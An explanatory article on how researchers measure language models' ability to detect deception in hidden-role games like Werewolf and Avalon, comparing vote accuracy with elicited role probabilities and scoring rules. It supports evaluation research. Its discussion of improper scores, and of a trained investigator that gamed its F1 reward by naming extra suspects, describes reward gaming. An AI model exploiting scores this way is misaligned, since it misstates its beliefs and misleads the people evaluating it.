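# Vote accuracy and elicited role beliefs as measures of deception detection in hidden-role games

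## What does it mean for a language model to detect deception in a hidden-role game?

In a hidden-role game, each player receives a secret role on one of two opposing sides and has to infer the other players' roles from what they say and do. A classic example is Werewolf, also known as Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986. The werewolves are a minority who usually know one another and hide their roles, and the villagers, who are the majority, have to find them by talking.

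Since at least 2023, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play hidden-role games against one another, simple programs and people. One motive is safety. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Werewolf would join Game Arena, a public platform where AI models compete at games, and wrote that the game allows a test of "a model's ability to detect manipulation in others". However, researchers use the word "detect" for several things, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

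### How a round runs

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has models play a seven-player version of the game, with two werewolves against a majority side of five: a seer, a doctor and three ordinary villagers. The game takes place entirely in text, so players have no tone of voice or facial expressions to judge.

The game opens at night, with secret moves. The werewolves choose a player to kill. The seer chooses a player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The doctor chooses a player to protect, without knowing whom the werewolves chose. If the doctor chose the same player, nobody dies. In the morning all players hear who died, if anyone did, and the survivors speak in turn. They may claim any role, truthfully or not, and share or withhold what they know. Each survivor then votes for one player or abstains,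 and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Night and day alternate until one side wins. The majority side wins if both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win if there are as many of them as there are remaining players on the other side.

Foaster's Werewolf benchmark for language models adds a witch with two potions and an elected mayor who breaks ties. One of its games illustrates the deception. The real seer opened the first day by announcing, correctly, that the new mayor was a werewolf. The mayor called the accusation rushed and divisive and appealed for unity, without disputing the facts, and the village voted out the seer.

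Researchers also often use Avalon, where votes don't eliminate anyone. Players vote to approve or reject a team for a mission, and the team's members then secretly pass or fail it. The good side needs three successful missions out of five, but the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows from the start who is evil (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *AVALONBENCH*).

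### One villager, six other players

Suppose the observer is an ordinary villager in a seven-player game of Werewolf, and the other players are A, B, C, D, E and F. A and B are the werewolves. C, D, E and F are the seer, the doctor and the other two villagers, in some order. On the first night the doctor happened to protect the player the werewolves attacked, so all seven players are alive in the morning.

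Before anyone speaks, the observer knows that two of the six others are werewolves and has no reason to suspect one of them more than another. Each has a 1/3 chance of being a werewolf. The six chances add up to two, because there are two werewolves, and they should still add up to two after the discussion has pushed some of them up and others down. (Had someone died in the night, the dead player would have been an innocent, and each of the remaining five would have stood at 2/5.)

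It matters that the observer is an ordinary villager, because a werewolf knows from the start who the werewolves are, and a seer can find one by checking at night. Neither needs to detect a lie to do so. An ordinary villager has only the public record of speeches, votes and deaths, so if its judgement of A and B improves on 1/3, the improvement must come from that record or from luck.

### Four things that researchers call detection

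Suppose A now says, "I am the seer, and last night I found that D is a werewolf." The observer could detect the deception by judging this statement false. *WOLF* (Agarwal et al., 2025) measures this kind of detection. In its version of the game, speakers label their own statements as honest or deceptive, and listeners judge each statement separately.

A listener could judge every statement correctly and still not know whom to vote out. In WOLF, speakers labelled 69.4% of the analysed statements as deceptive, and far from all of these speakers were werewolves. Villagers in particular admitted to hedging and leaving things out, and their listeners mistook this caution for lying. The werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive, so about a quarter were honest by their own account.

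The observer could also come to believe that A is a werewolf. A role belief is about a player, and it draws on everything that player has said and done, including true statements. It also comes in degrees. If the observer finds A credible, A's accusation of D might raise the observer's probability that D is a werewolf from 1/3 to 1/2. If not, the accusation might make the observer more suspicious of A. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how far an accusation shifts an observer's beliefs about the accuser and the accused.

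Whether language models "believe" anything is disputed, but a modest sense of the word is enough to score a game. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a single hidden number that an observer can use to predict a model's answers to many differently worded questions. They found this idea useful for highly capable models on material that included Werewolf transcripts.

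Voting against A is different, because a vote is a move in the game. The player casts it to bring about a result, and the other players will read it as evidence about the voter. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* that "Without belief, a vote is just an action." In the game with the accused mayor, the votes against the seer were plainly mistakes for anyone on the majority side. But the log would show the same vote from a villager who thought the seer was lying and from one who half believed the seer but went along with the group for the sake of unity.

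Finally, researchers speak of detection when the majority side wins. A win has the weakest link to any one player's judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that a player may decide well and still lose because teammates blunder afterwards, or decide poorly and win because the opponents make mistakes. Five players share the result, and some may have contributed nothing to it.

Even for a single player, winning depends on more than finding the werewolves. The agents of Xu and colleagues work in stages. A language model first deduces the role of every other player and rates how reliable each one is, then it proposes several possible moves, and a small separately trained network picks one of them. In games with copies of the full agent, an agent on the majority side won 30% of the time. When the researchers kept the deduction stage and let the language model pick the move itself, the figure fell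 to 23%. The method of working out who the werewolves were had not changed. (Deduction does count for something: with all three stages removed, the agent won 16%.)

The same gap between identifying roles and winning appears in Avalon, where GPT-3.5 judged other players' sides slightly more accurately than a rule-based program but won fewer games. Since Avalon has no vote against a person, Light and colleagues asked the good players which side they thought each of the others was on. GPT-3.5, playing an uninformed good role with discussion allowed, was 76.0% accurate and won 22.2% of its games. The rule-based program, in the same role, was 71.8% accurate and won 38.2%.

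This comparison rests on only 30 games for GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the researchers suspected that the language models gave their identities away during discussion. If so, the 76.0% partly reflects how badly the opponents lied. The program used only mission results, so access to the discussion gained the language model about four points over a player that ignored it. The comparison still shows that the two numbers can rank the same pair of players in opposite orders.

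### What researchers want and what they record

Kelly hopes this research will help build agents that safeguard against bad actors. For that purpose, belief is the most important sense of detecting deception, because such an agent has to know whom to distrust. A list of false sentences does not identify those people, since honest people hedge and liars often tell the truth. Votes and wins are only indirect evidence of what an agent believes, because they also depend on tactics and other players' conduct.

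Yet many studies rely on votes and wins. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* describes earlier work on Werewolf agents as mainly concerned with outcomes such as winning and losing. The Game Arena leaderboard of January 2026 gave each model one "Equilibrium Rating", next to the average cost of a game. Foaster ranks models by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess that rises with each win, and by more when the opponent is strong. It calculates separate ratings for play as a werewolf and as a villager, and treats the villager rating as a measure of resistance to manipulation. Separate ratings improve on a single figure, but they are still based on who won.

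The reasons are mostly practical. The game already produces votes and results, votes can be checked immediately against the true roles, and the same count works for a human, a language model or a simple program. Measuring beliefs requires asking an extra question and deciding how far to trust the answer. It is also easy to collect data that resemble beliefs but are not quite the same. In some games, Foaster records how players intend to vote before and after each speech, which shows whose intended vote changed but not what they believed about roles. In one game, a villager told the others that it was voting for a player called Diana "at ~75%". This may have been the villager's estimate of the probability that Diana was a werewolf, or its commitment to the vote. Because the remark was public, it may also have been meant to persuade others.

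Adding the extra question can take little effort. In the Werewolf prompts of *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), the model returns a belief and, separately, the name of the player it votes for at the voting stage. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven-player game as the example above and reports how accurately its agents predict roles separately from how often they win.

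### Two measures and a disagreement

Two alternative measures describe how well a model detects deception. Vote accuracy is the share of votes cast by the majority side that name a player on the minority side. It can be calculated from the game log alone. The other measure involves asking the model, outside the moves of the game, how likely each other player is to be a werewolf, and scoring these elicited beliefs against the true roles. The usual scores, the Brier score and log loss, reward a model for giving high probabilities to the actual werewolves and low ones to everyone else, and penalize confident errors most.

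A model's vote and its stated beliefs about roles will often agree. When they disagree, it is unclear which better measures the model's skill at detecting deception. One argument for the vote is that it affects the outcome of the game, while a stated probability does not. But the vote depends on the model's goals in the game and on what the other players are doing, as well as on what the model has worked out about their roles.

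After the discussion, the villager from the earlier example is asked privately how likely each of its six fellow players is to be a werewolf. It answers 70% for A, 50% for C, 30% for B, 20% each for D and E, and 10% for F. Its top suspect, A, is a werewolf. But three other players have already announced that they will vote for C, and nobody else has mentioned A. The villager would rather help remove a fairly suspicious player than cast a lone vote that changes nothing, so it votes for C, who is innocent. This vote counts as a miss when measuring vote accuracy, but the elicited beliefs show that the villager found one of the two werewolves, mostly missed the other, and was too suspicious of C.

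Gao and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which one player ranks as the most likely werewolf but another receives the vote, and they don't count it as an error without looking further. The probabilities in their system come from a separate rule-based program, not from the model's own statements. The mismatch can also make a model look better at detecting deception than it is. If the observer had suspected C most but joined a crowd voting against A, the log would show a correct vote even though the observer had picked the wrong suspect.

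## What does vote accuracy measure, and how is it computed?

Vote accuracy is the share of majority-side votes that name a minority-side player. On the first day of the seven-player game described above, all five majority-side players are alive and may vote. If all five vote and three of them name A or B, the two werewolves, vote accuracy for that day is 3/5, or 60%. To score a model, researchers pool its votes over many games.

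Before they can do the division, they have to settle which votes to include, and studies settle this differently.

### Which votes count

Vote accuracy excludes werewolves' votes, because a werewolf already knows who its partner is. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 social games, including a six-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, and counted the werewolves' votes separately. As a werewolf, GPT-5-mini never voted against its living partner. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, did so in 36% of its votes, which probably reflects confusion and has nothing to do with detecting lies.

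A voter can normally choose any living player except itself. Models sometimes vote for a dead player, and in SocialGym this counts as wrong, just like a vote for an innocent player. The score therefore drops even though the mistake comes from losing track of the game, not from a werewolf's deception.

The way researchers count abstentions can change vote accuracy a great deal. Suppose a model has ten chances to vote, votes four times and is right three times. Its accuracy is 75% if the researchers exclude the abstentions and 30% if they count them as wrong. Excluding abstentions rewards a model for voting only when it is sure, while counting them as wrong penalizes it for abstaining even when it has little evidence.

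Garbled replies raise the same problem. SocialGym's software treats an unreadable reply as no action, and the vote analysis uses only accepted votes. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) instead replaces an invalid vote with a random valid one, which pulls a model's score towards chance. Chance is 50% in that game, so a model that garbles one vote in ten and gets 80% of its valid votes right would score 77%.

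Vote accuracy also differs from elimination accuracy, the share of eliminations that remove a werewolf. Suppose the observer, C and E vote for A, a werewolf, while D and F vote for C, who is innocent. Three of the five majority-side votes are correct, so vote accuracy is 60%. But if both werewolves also vote for C, the group eliminates C by four votes to three. In another round, two correct votes might be enough to eliminate a werewolf if the other votes are scattered. Whether the village wins also depends on the night moves and later days.

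### The chance rate

The chance rate is the vote accuracy a voter would get by choosing at random among the players it may vote for. For the villager in the example, it is 1/3 on the first day. If the village then votes out an innocent player and the werewolves kill another in the night, five players remain. Two of the four players a surviving villager can vote for are now werewolves, so the chance rate rises to 1/2.

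A model that votes correctly 50% of the time on both days does better than guessing on the first day but not on the second. If the village had removed a werewolf on the first day, only one of the four would be a werewolf on the second, so the chance rate would be 1/4 and 50% accuracy would be twice that rate.

When researchers pool votes from several days, they have to average the chance rate over the same votes. In the case where two innocent players leave, the majority side casts five votes at a chance rate of 1/3 and three at 1/2, for a pooled rate of about 40%. Because the pooled rate depends on which players leave, models in the same study can have different chance rates. In SocialGym's Werewolf, the rate was 39% for GPT-5-mini and 43% for three of the smallest models, probably because a strong village removes one werewolf early and then has only one left to find.

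A simple correction is to subtract the chance rate from the accuracy and divide the result by one minus the chance rate, which is the largest possible improvement over chance. An accuracy of 50% then becomes 0.25 on the first day, a quarter of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, and zero on the second day.

### Ten models in six hidden-role games

SocialGym applies the same count to six hidden-role games. In each game, one model fills every majority seat and a different model fills every minority seat. Each model played 27 games on each side.

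The games differ in what the minority hides. In Undercover, two of six players have a slightly different secret word from the other four, and all six describe their word without saying it. In Spyfall, one of four players does not know a location that the others share, and in Chameleon, one of five does not know the secret word. In Insider, the group finds a word by asking yes-or-no questions, and one player secretly knows it from the start. Like Avalon, which is based on it, Resistance has no vote against a person, so He and colleagues instead measure how often a team proposed by a majority-side leader contains no spy.

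A model reliably beats chance if its 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying accuracies compatible with the observed votes, lies entirely above its chance rate. Qwen3-32B named a werewolf in 63% of 137 votes, so its interval is roughly 55% to 71%, well above its chance rate of 40%. Gemma3-4B did so in 36% of 137 votes, and its interval of about 28% to 44% includes its chance rate of 42%. The table gives all the results in per cent, and an asterisk marks those with no reliable advantage over chance.

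| Model | Werewolf | Undercover | Spyfall | Chameleon | Insider | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 99 | 60 | 82 | 27* | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 88 | 64 | 57 | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 84 | 44* | 29* | 20* | 47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 65 | 75 | 51 | 37 | 19* | 20* |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 | 72 | 51 | 24* | 48 | 20* |
| Gemma3-12B | 59 | 68 | 61 | 32* | 20* | 19* |
| Gemma3-4B | 36* | 40* | 60 | 6* | 44 | 31* |
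| Qwen3-4B | 37* | 55 | 41* | 24* | 23* | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35* | 46* | 32* | 28* | 19* | 22* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16* | 38* | 31* | 20* | 75 | 19* |
| Chance rate | 39–43 | 33–44 | 36–39 | 25 | 25 | 18–26 |

Only GPT-4o reliably beat chance in all six games. The four smallest models failed to do so in Werewolf, as did seven of the ten models in Chameleon. The strongest model overall was GPT-5-mini, so these results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

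A model marked with an asterisk was not necessarily guessing at random. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, named a werewolf in only 16% of its votes, far below the 43% expected from random voting. Its villagers may have followed the werewolves' accusations or named dead players, but the score does not distinguish between these errors.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The highest in the table is GPT-5-mini's 99% in Undercover, where the game does not tell players which side they are on. A player with the odd word may describe it honestly, and the others vote for that player because the description doesn't fit. Voting correctly takes skill at comparing descriptions, but there is often no lie to detect.

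Qwen3-1.7B is the weakest model in the study, but it has by far the best vote accuracy in Insider, at 75%. Its questions were so poor that only 16% received a "yes", so the player who knew the word usually had to say it, which revealed that player's role. GPT-5-mini's players were better at the game and found the word together, which left them with little evidence about who had known it, so they scored only 27%.

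Tactical advice can also change vote accuracy. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write itself a guide to Werewolf, which recommended voting for someone to see who would defend them. Playing as villagers, the model cast 48% of its votes for a werewolf with the guide and 68% without it. The 20-point drop could come entirely from votes that weren't meant to identify the most likely werewolf.

### What the seer already knows

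SocialGym's Werewolf figures include the votes of the seer and the witch, who belong to the majority side but have private information. The seer's vote prompt in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* requires the model to combine the roles it has verified at night with what the players have said.

A seer can score well on vote accuracy without listening to anyone. In the seven-player game, a seer that checks a random player on the first night finds a werewolf one time in three and can then vote correctly. Otherwise it has cleared one innocent player, and a random vote among the remaining five is correct two times in five. This seer therefore votes correctly 60% of the time on the first day, compared with about 33% by chance.

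He and colleagues replayed 270 games of Werewolf without discussion to test how much it contributes. Seers still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting (41%). Werewolves won 73% of games without discussion and 56% with it. They still won 69% when each model instead had a private turn to reason before voting, so discussion helped the villagers mainly by letting them hear the other players.

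The discussion that ordinary villagers heard included the seer's report of its night checks. Believing a true report takes very little judgement unless a werewolf disputes it. To measure deception detection, it would be better to report ordinary villagers' votes separately, and better still to split those votes by whether a seer had already named a werewolf.

### Votes within a game are not independent

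GPT-5-mini's score in Werewolf is based on 151 majority-side votes, but they come from 27 games. The voters within a game are copies of one model and hear the same speeches, so if a werewolf lies well, several of them are likely to vote wrongly. In Qwen3-1.7B's Insider games, the other players copied one player's accusation word for word, so a single judgement could produce several correct votes. Players in two other SocialGym games also often followed a public call to vote someone out.

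If votes in the same game are positively correlated, a Wilson interval that treats every vote as a separate trial is too narrow. A standard approximation divides the number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of votes per game and *r* is the correlation between votes in the same game. In Chameleon, four majority-side players each vote once per game, so 27 games yield at most 108 votes. If *r* were 0.5, those votes would carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. Gemma3-27B's 37% would then have an interval of about 24% to 52%, which includes the chance rate of 25%, so the model would get an asterisk.

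The Werewolf results are more robust. Gemma3-12B scores lowest of the six models that beat chance in that game, but assuming the same correlation, its confidence interval would still start at about 45%, above the 40% chance rate. Researchers can calculate the interval without guessing the correlation by resampling whole games instead of single votes.

### A game with one vote that matters

Costa and Vicente simplified the game so that a vote reflects almost only a judgement about who is lying. Their Mini-Mafia has four players, made up of a mafioso (equivalent to the werewolf), a detective (equivalent to the seer), and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills one villager, and the detective always investigates the mafioso and learns their role.

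The three survivors (a villager, the detective and the mafioso) hold two rounds of discussion and then vote without seeing one another's votes. The villager knows that one of the other two is the mafioso, so the chance rate is 1/2. The detective and the mafioso will normally vote against each other, so the villager's vote usually decides the game. There is also only one mafioso to find and no later day to plan for, so the villager has no obvious reason to vote for anyone but its top suspect.

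Ten models played 14,000 games. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, which is consistent with guessing. The ranking did not follow model size or price. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also ranked above Claude Sonnet 4. Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and the ranking is weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

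Even here, the score depends on the other players. With Grok 3 Mini as the villager, the majority side won 98 of 100 games when GPT-5 Mini played both detective and mafioso, but 70 when Mistral 7B played both. Some detectives gave the villager almost no useful information. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games as detective. Detectives also did better when they spoke last, winning 71.7% of those games compared with 64.6% overall.

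Costa and Vicente try to separate the three players' contributions with a formula for *p*, the probability that the mafioso wins:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is the villager's "detection" score. When the researchers fitted the formula to some combinations of models and used it to predict win rates in others, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always guessing 50%.

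The formula also shows that a villager with a high *v* responds strongly to whichever speaker is more effective, which is an unusual meaning of "detection". If the detective is one unit better than the mafioso, raising *v* from 1 to 2 lifts the majority side's chance of winning from 73% to 88%. If the mafioso is one unit better, the same change lowers it from 27% to 12%. A villager with a high *v* votes well in most of these games because the detective is usually more effective, but it would be easier to fool if the mafioso were.

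Even in a game this small, the majority side can win after one of its members votes for the wrong player. In one game Mistral 7B, as the mafioso, answered the detective's accusation by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. The villager still voted for the detective, and the mafioso voted for the villager. This produced a three-way tie, and the majority side won because the random tie-break removed the mafioso.

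### Agreement with expert players

In some hidden-role games, players never vote to name a suspect. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority plays against a hidden fascist minority, and everyone votes "yes" or "no" on a proposed government of two players. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) therefore puts models into situations from games between experienced human players and measures how often a model votes as the human did. The comparison covers only cases where the chancellor (one of the government's two members) chosen by the model has the same role as the one chosen by the human.

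A simple rule-based program matched the experts' votes 86.7% of the time, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters only 59.7%. These figures would be misleading as a measure of deception detection, because the program votes "yes" whenever it plays a liberal, whoever the candidates are. It therefore agrees with experts most of the time without checking for deception. Experts can also be deceived, or have tactical reasons to approve a government they distrust. Comparing votes with those of players who later won would have the same weakness, since neither experts' nor winners' votes reliably show who was lying.

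### What a single name leaves out

When a vote names a suspect, it can be checked against the true roles, but it records only one name. In the seven-player game, one villager might be nearly certain that A and B are the werewolves. Another might give A a 35% chance of being a werewolf and each of the other five players 33%. If both vote for A, they receive the same score, although the second villager has learned almost nothing.

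The vote also doesn't record whom else the voter suspected. A villager that suspects C slightly more than A and one that has never suspected A both score zero if they vote for C. And since a vote for either werewolf counts as correct, a model can reach 100% on the first day by always voting for the one that is easier to spot, without knowing who the other is.

Despite these losses, votes have the advantages already mentioned. They take no extra work to record, don't require trusting a model's account of its own beliefs, and affect the game. In one Mini-Mafia game, Claude Sonnet 4 was the villager and told the others, "I'm leaning toward believing Diana." Diana was the detective and had correctly named the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4 then voted against her, and the mafioso won. Someone deciding whether to rely on such an agent would need to know about that vote, whatever the model believed when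 it spoke.

Votes are also available for games not designed as experiments. Bauer's data include about 25,000 old Secret Hitler games between people, recorded without their chat. Researchers can no longer ask those players whom they suspected, but the logs contain their votes.

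## How are role beliefs elicited and scored?

Players name only one suspect when they vote, so researchers have to ask them whom else they suspect and how strongly. The kind of answer researchers ask for limits which scores they can calculate.

### Probabilities, labels and levels

Light and colleagues ask models playing Avalon how likely they think each of the five players is to be good. The model gives each player a probability between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, and may answer 0.5 if it is unsure.

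In the paper's sample answer, the model assigns a 0.95 probability of being good to itself and two other players, and 0.50 to the remaining two. The implied probabilities of being evil add up to 1.15, but they should add up to 2 because the game always has two evil players. The model also gives itself a 5% chance of being evil, even though the prompt told it that it is good.

Light and colleagues convert these probabilities to labels before scoring them. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as "good" and anything lower as "evil", and the accuracy mentioned earlier (76.0% for GPT-3.5) is the share of players' sides labelled correctly. This treats an unsure 0.5 as a definite "good", and the sample answer counts as calling all five players good. Three of the five are good, so a model that labelled everyone "good" would score 60% if its own side counts, as it seems to in the paper's formula. GPT-3.5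 scored 60.7% without discussion.

In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) have the model give each player a probability for every role in the game, and each player's probabilities must add up to 1. The model also gives its best assignment of roles to all players, with the right number of each role. Their six-player Avalon games have one Merlin, one Percival (a good player who knows that one of two people is Merlin), two ordinary servants and two evil players with different roles, so there are 360 possible assignments.

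The researchers compare these answers with the output of CSP4SDG, a program that calculates the probability of each player's role. A language model first translates the game log into a list of constraints. Some are certain. For example, if a mission received one "fail" card, at least one member of the team is evil. The program deletes every role assignment that breaks such a constraint, then weights the rest by how well they fit what the players said. A claim such as "I am Percival" multiplies the weight of every assignment that agrees with it by 10,000, while a vague suspicion increases it only slightly. The program then divides each weight by the total. The probability that a player is Percival is the sum of the resulting values for all assignments in which that player is Percival.

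Because the program works with whole assignments, its table always contains the right number of evil players. However, it treats flat claims as almost certainly true, so an evil player's false claim would make the table badly wrong if nobody contradicted it.

Other researchers ask for labels. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, recruited people to read the logs of six games that they had not played in. After each round, the readers marked every player as good, evil, Merlin or "I don't know". They could not look ahead or change earlier answers, so the labels show how each reader's opinion developed. (Asking before and after a single speech would show how an accusation shifts it.)

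Stepputtis and colleagues also gave the logs to language models, but without the option to answer "I don't know". They scored both people and models with F1, which combines precision (the share of players labelled evil who are evil) with recall (the share of evil players who get that label). On evil players, people scored 0.72, random labels 0.34 and GPT-4 at best 0.58. GPT-4 scored only 0.46 when it was given just the latest round and its own labels from the round before. An early mistake can then persist because the model can no longer check it against the earlier conversation.

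Labels make it easy to compare models with people, but they don't distinguish slight suspicion from near-certainty. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded scale. One good player in a five-player version of Avalon acts as an investigator. After each round, it rates its suspicion of every other player as minimal, mild, moderate, strong or extreme, and names the players it thinks are evil.

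The main test is whether those names exactly match the evil pair at the end of the game. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 found the pair in 18 of 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. These models clearly do better than chance, at least on dialogue that language models wrote with an assigned tactic for each speaker. But 25 games are too few to rank them with confidence. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 86% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from about 30% to 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

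The five levels rank the suspects, but "strong" isn't assigned a specific probability. Saad and colleagues train their own model with a reward they call suspicion calibration, which depends only on whether the evil players receive higher levels than the good ones. A model could therefore satisfy it while being far too confident in all its judgments.

### Suspicion scores that are not probabilities

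Some numbers between 0 and 1 look like role beliefs but mean something else. In *WOLF*, listeners give every statement a suspicion score, from 0 for full trust to 1 for certain deception. The software then blends the new score with the listener's earlier suspicion of the same speaker:

new suspicion = 0.7 × score for this statement + 0.3 × old suspicion

Suppose a listener's suspicion of A is 0.5, and A says something the listener considers an obvious lie and scores at 0.9. The suspicion rises to 0.78. If A then makes one harmless remark, which the listener scores at 0.1, it drops to 0.30. The probability that A is a werewolf should not fall this much, because a harmless remark does little to explain away the lie.

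The averages can't be read as role probabilities either. At the end of the game, villagers' average suspicion was 46% for werewolves, 54% for the seer and 52% for the doctor. WOLF's games have eight players and two werewolves, so a villager should start with a suspicion of 2/7, or 29%, for each other player. Suspicion of about 50% for all seven would imply three or four werewolves.

WOLF's detection results therefore concern statements, not players. When listeners flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had labelled it deceptive 71–73% of the time (precision). Across all statements, the listeners' verdicts matched the speakers' labels only 52% of the time (accuracy). Speakers labelled 69.4% of their statements deceptive, so a listener that flagged every statement would score about 69% on both measures. The listeners' precision was barely higher than this, and their accuracy was much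 lower.

These figures are rough. Accuracy and precision calculated from the paper's own counts are 57% and 77%, and the paper gives the total number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

### The Brier score and log loss

The remaining measures need actual probabilities. Suppose researchers have asked a villager how likely each other player is to be a werewolf. Let *q* be the stated probability for one player, and let *y* be 1 if that player is a werewolf and 0 if not. The player's contribution to the Brier score is

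(*q* − *y*)²

and the score is the average over all the players rated. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. A perfect set of answers scores 0, and a set that is certain and wrong about everyone scores 1.

Log loss uses the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the villager gave to the truth. Each werewolf contributes −ln *q* and every other player contributes −ln(1 − *q*), and the score is again the average.

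The Brier score and log loss differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a villager gives an innocent player a 90% chance of being a werewolf, the Brier contribution is 0.81 and the log loss contribution is 2.30. At 99%, the Brier contribution rises to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss contribution, which has no maximum, doubles to 4.61.

The Brier score and log loss can both be used with several roles. For the Brier score, researchers add up the squared differences between the probability of each role and the outcome, which is 1 for the true role and 0 for the others. Suppose the villager is judging player A and assigns 0.5 to werewolf, 0.3 to seer, 0.1 to doctor and 0.1 to villager. A is a werewolf, so the sum is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.36. If the villager had assigned the other 0.5 entirely to seer, the sum would be 0.50. Log loss is 0.69 in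 both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the true role.

With two roles, this version of the Brier score is twice the simple one, so readers need to know which version each paper uses before comparing scores.

Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide the roles. Xu and colleagues argue for exact roles, since players who know the others' abilities can interpret their actions better. That makes sense for playing well, but a model that confuses the seer with the doctor has not necessarily missed a lie. To measure deception detection, researchers can add up the probabilities of the roles on each side and score only the totals.

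### Why honest answers score best

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so a model does best on average by stating the probability it actually holds. For the Brier score, the proof is short. Suppose the model believes that A is a werewolf with probability *p* but states *q*. With probability *p* its score will be (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it will be *q*². The score it should expect is

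*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the stated probability. The squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score is 0.24 when it states 60% and 0.40 when it states 100%.

For log loss, the expected score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is zero where *p*/*q* equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which again means *q* = *p*. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

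CSP4SDG's main measure, marginal accuracy, lacks this property. It is the average probability that a model gives to each player's true role, so higher is better. That sounds reasonable, but consider the same model, which believes *p* and states *q*. It should expect

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

The expected score is linear in the stated probability *q*. If the model's actual belief *p* is above one half, it maximizes its expected score by stating 100%, and if *p* is below one half, by stating 0%. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.52 if it states 60% and 0.60 if it states 100%.

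On the first day of the seven-player game, a villager who has learned nothing should give each of the six others a 1/3 chance of guilt, which earns a marginal accuracy of 0.556. The same villager would earn 0.667 by declaring all six certainly innocent. Requiring the probabilities to add up to two would prevent this, but the villager could still gain by putting 100% on the two likeliest suspects and zero on everyone else.

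The incentive matters most when researchers train a model on the score. Saad and colleagues reward their investigator for the F1 of the names it gives. Naming three players, including both evil ones, earns 0.8, while naming two with one mistake earns 0.5, so an extra name lowers the score less than a wrong one. After a round of reinforcement learning on their original set of rewards, the model named more players per round in Avalon games between humans. The share of games in which it named exactly the right pair fell from 46.7% to 30.0%. Saad and colleagues suggest that a reward that takes the number of names into account might help, but have not tried it.

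### Two models and one game

In this example, two models each play the ordinary villager in the seven-player game, where A and B are the werewolves. The table shows what the models state after the discussion and how different measures score their answers. For comparison, it includes an uninformed villager who gives every other player a 1/3 probability of being a werewolf. The row for sides uses Light and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5.

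| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (werewolf) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| B (werewolf) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Top suspect | D (wrong) | A (right) | none |
| Sides right | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Marginal accuracy (higher is better) | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.556 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.198 | 0.222 |
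| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.525 | 0.720 | 0.637 |

If both models vote for their top suspects, Model 2 votes correctly and Model 1 doesn't. Model 2 also identifies more players' sides correctly and has higher marginal accuracy, but Model 1 does better on both proper scores.

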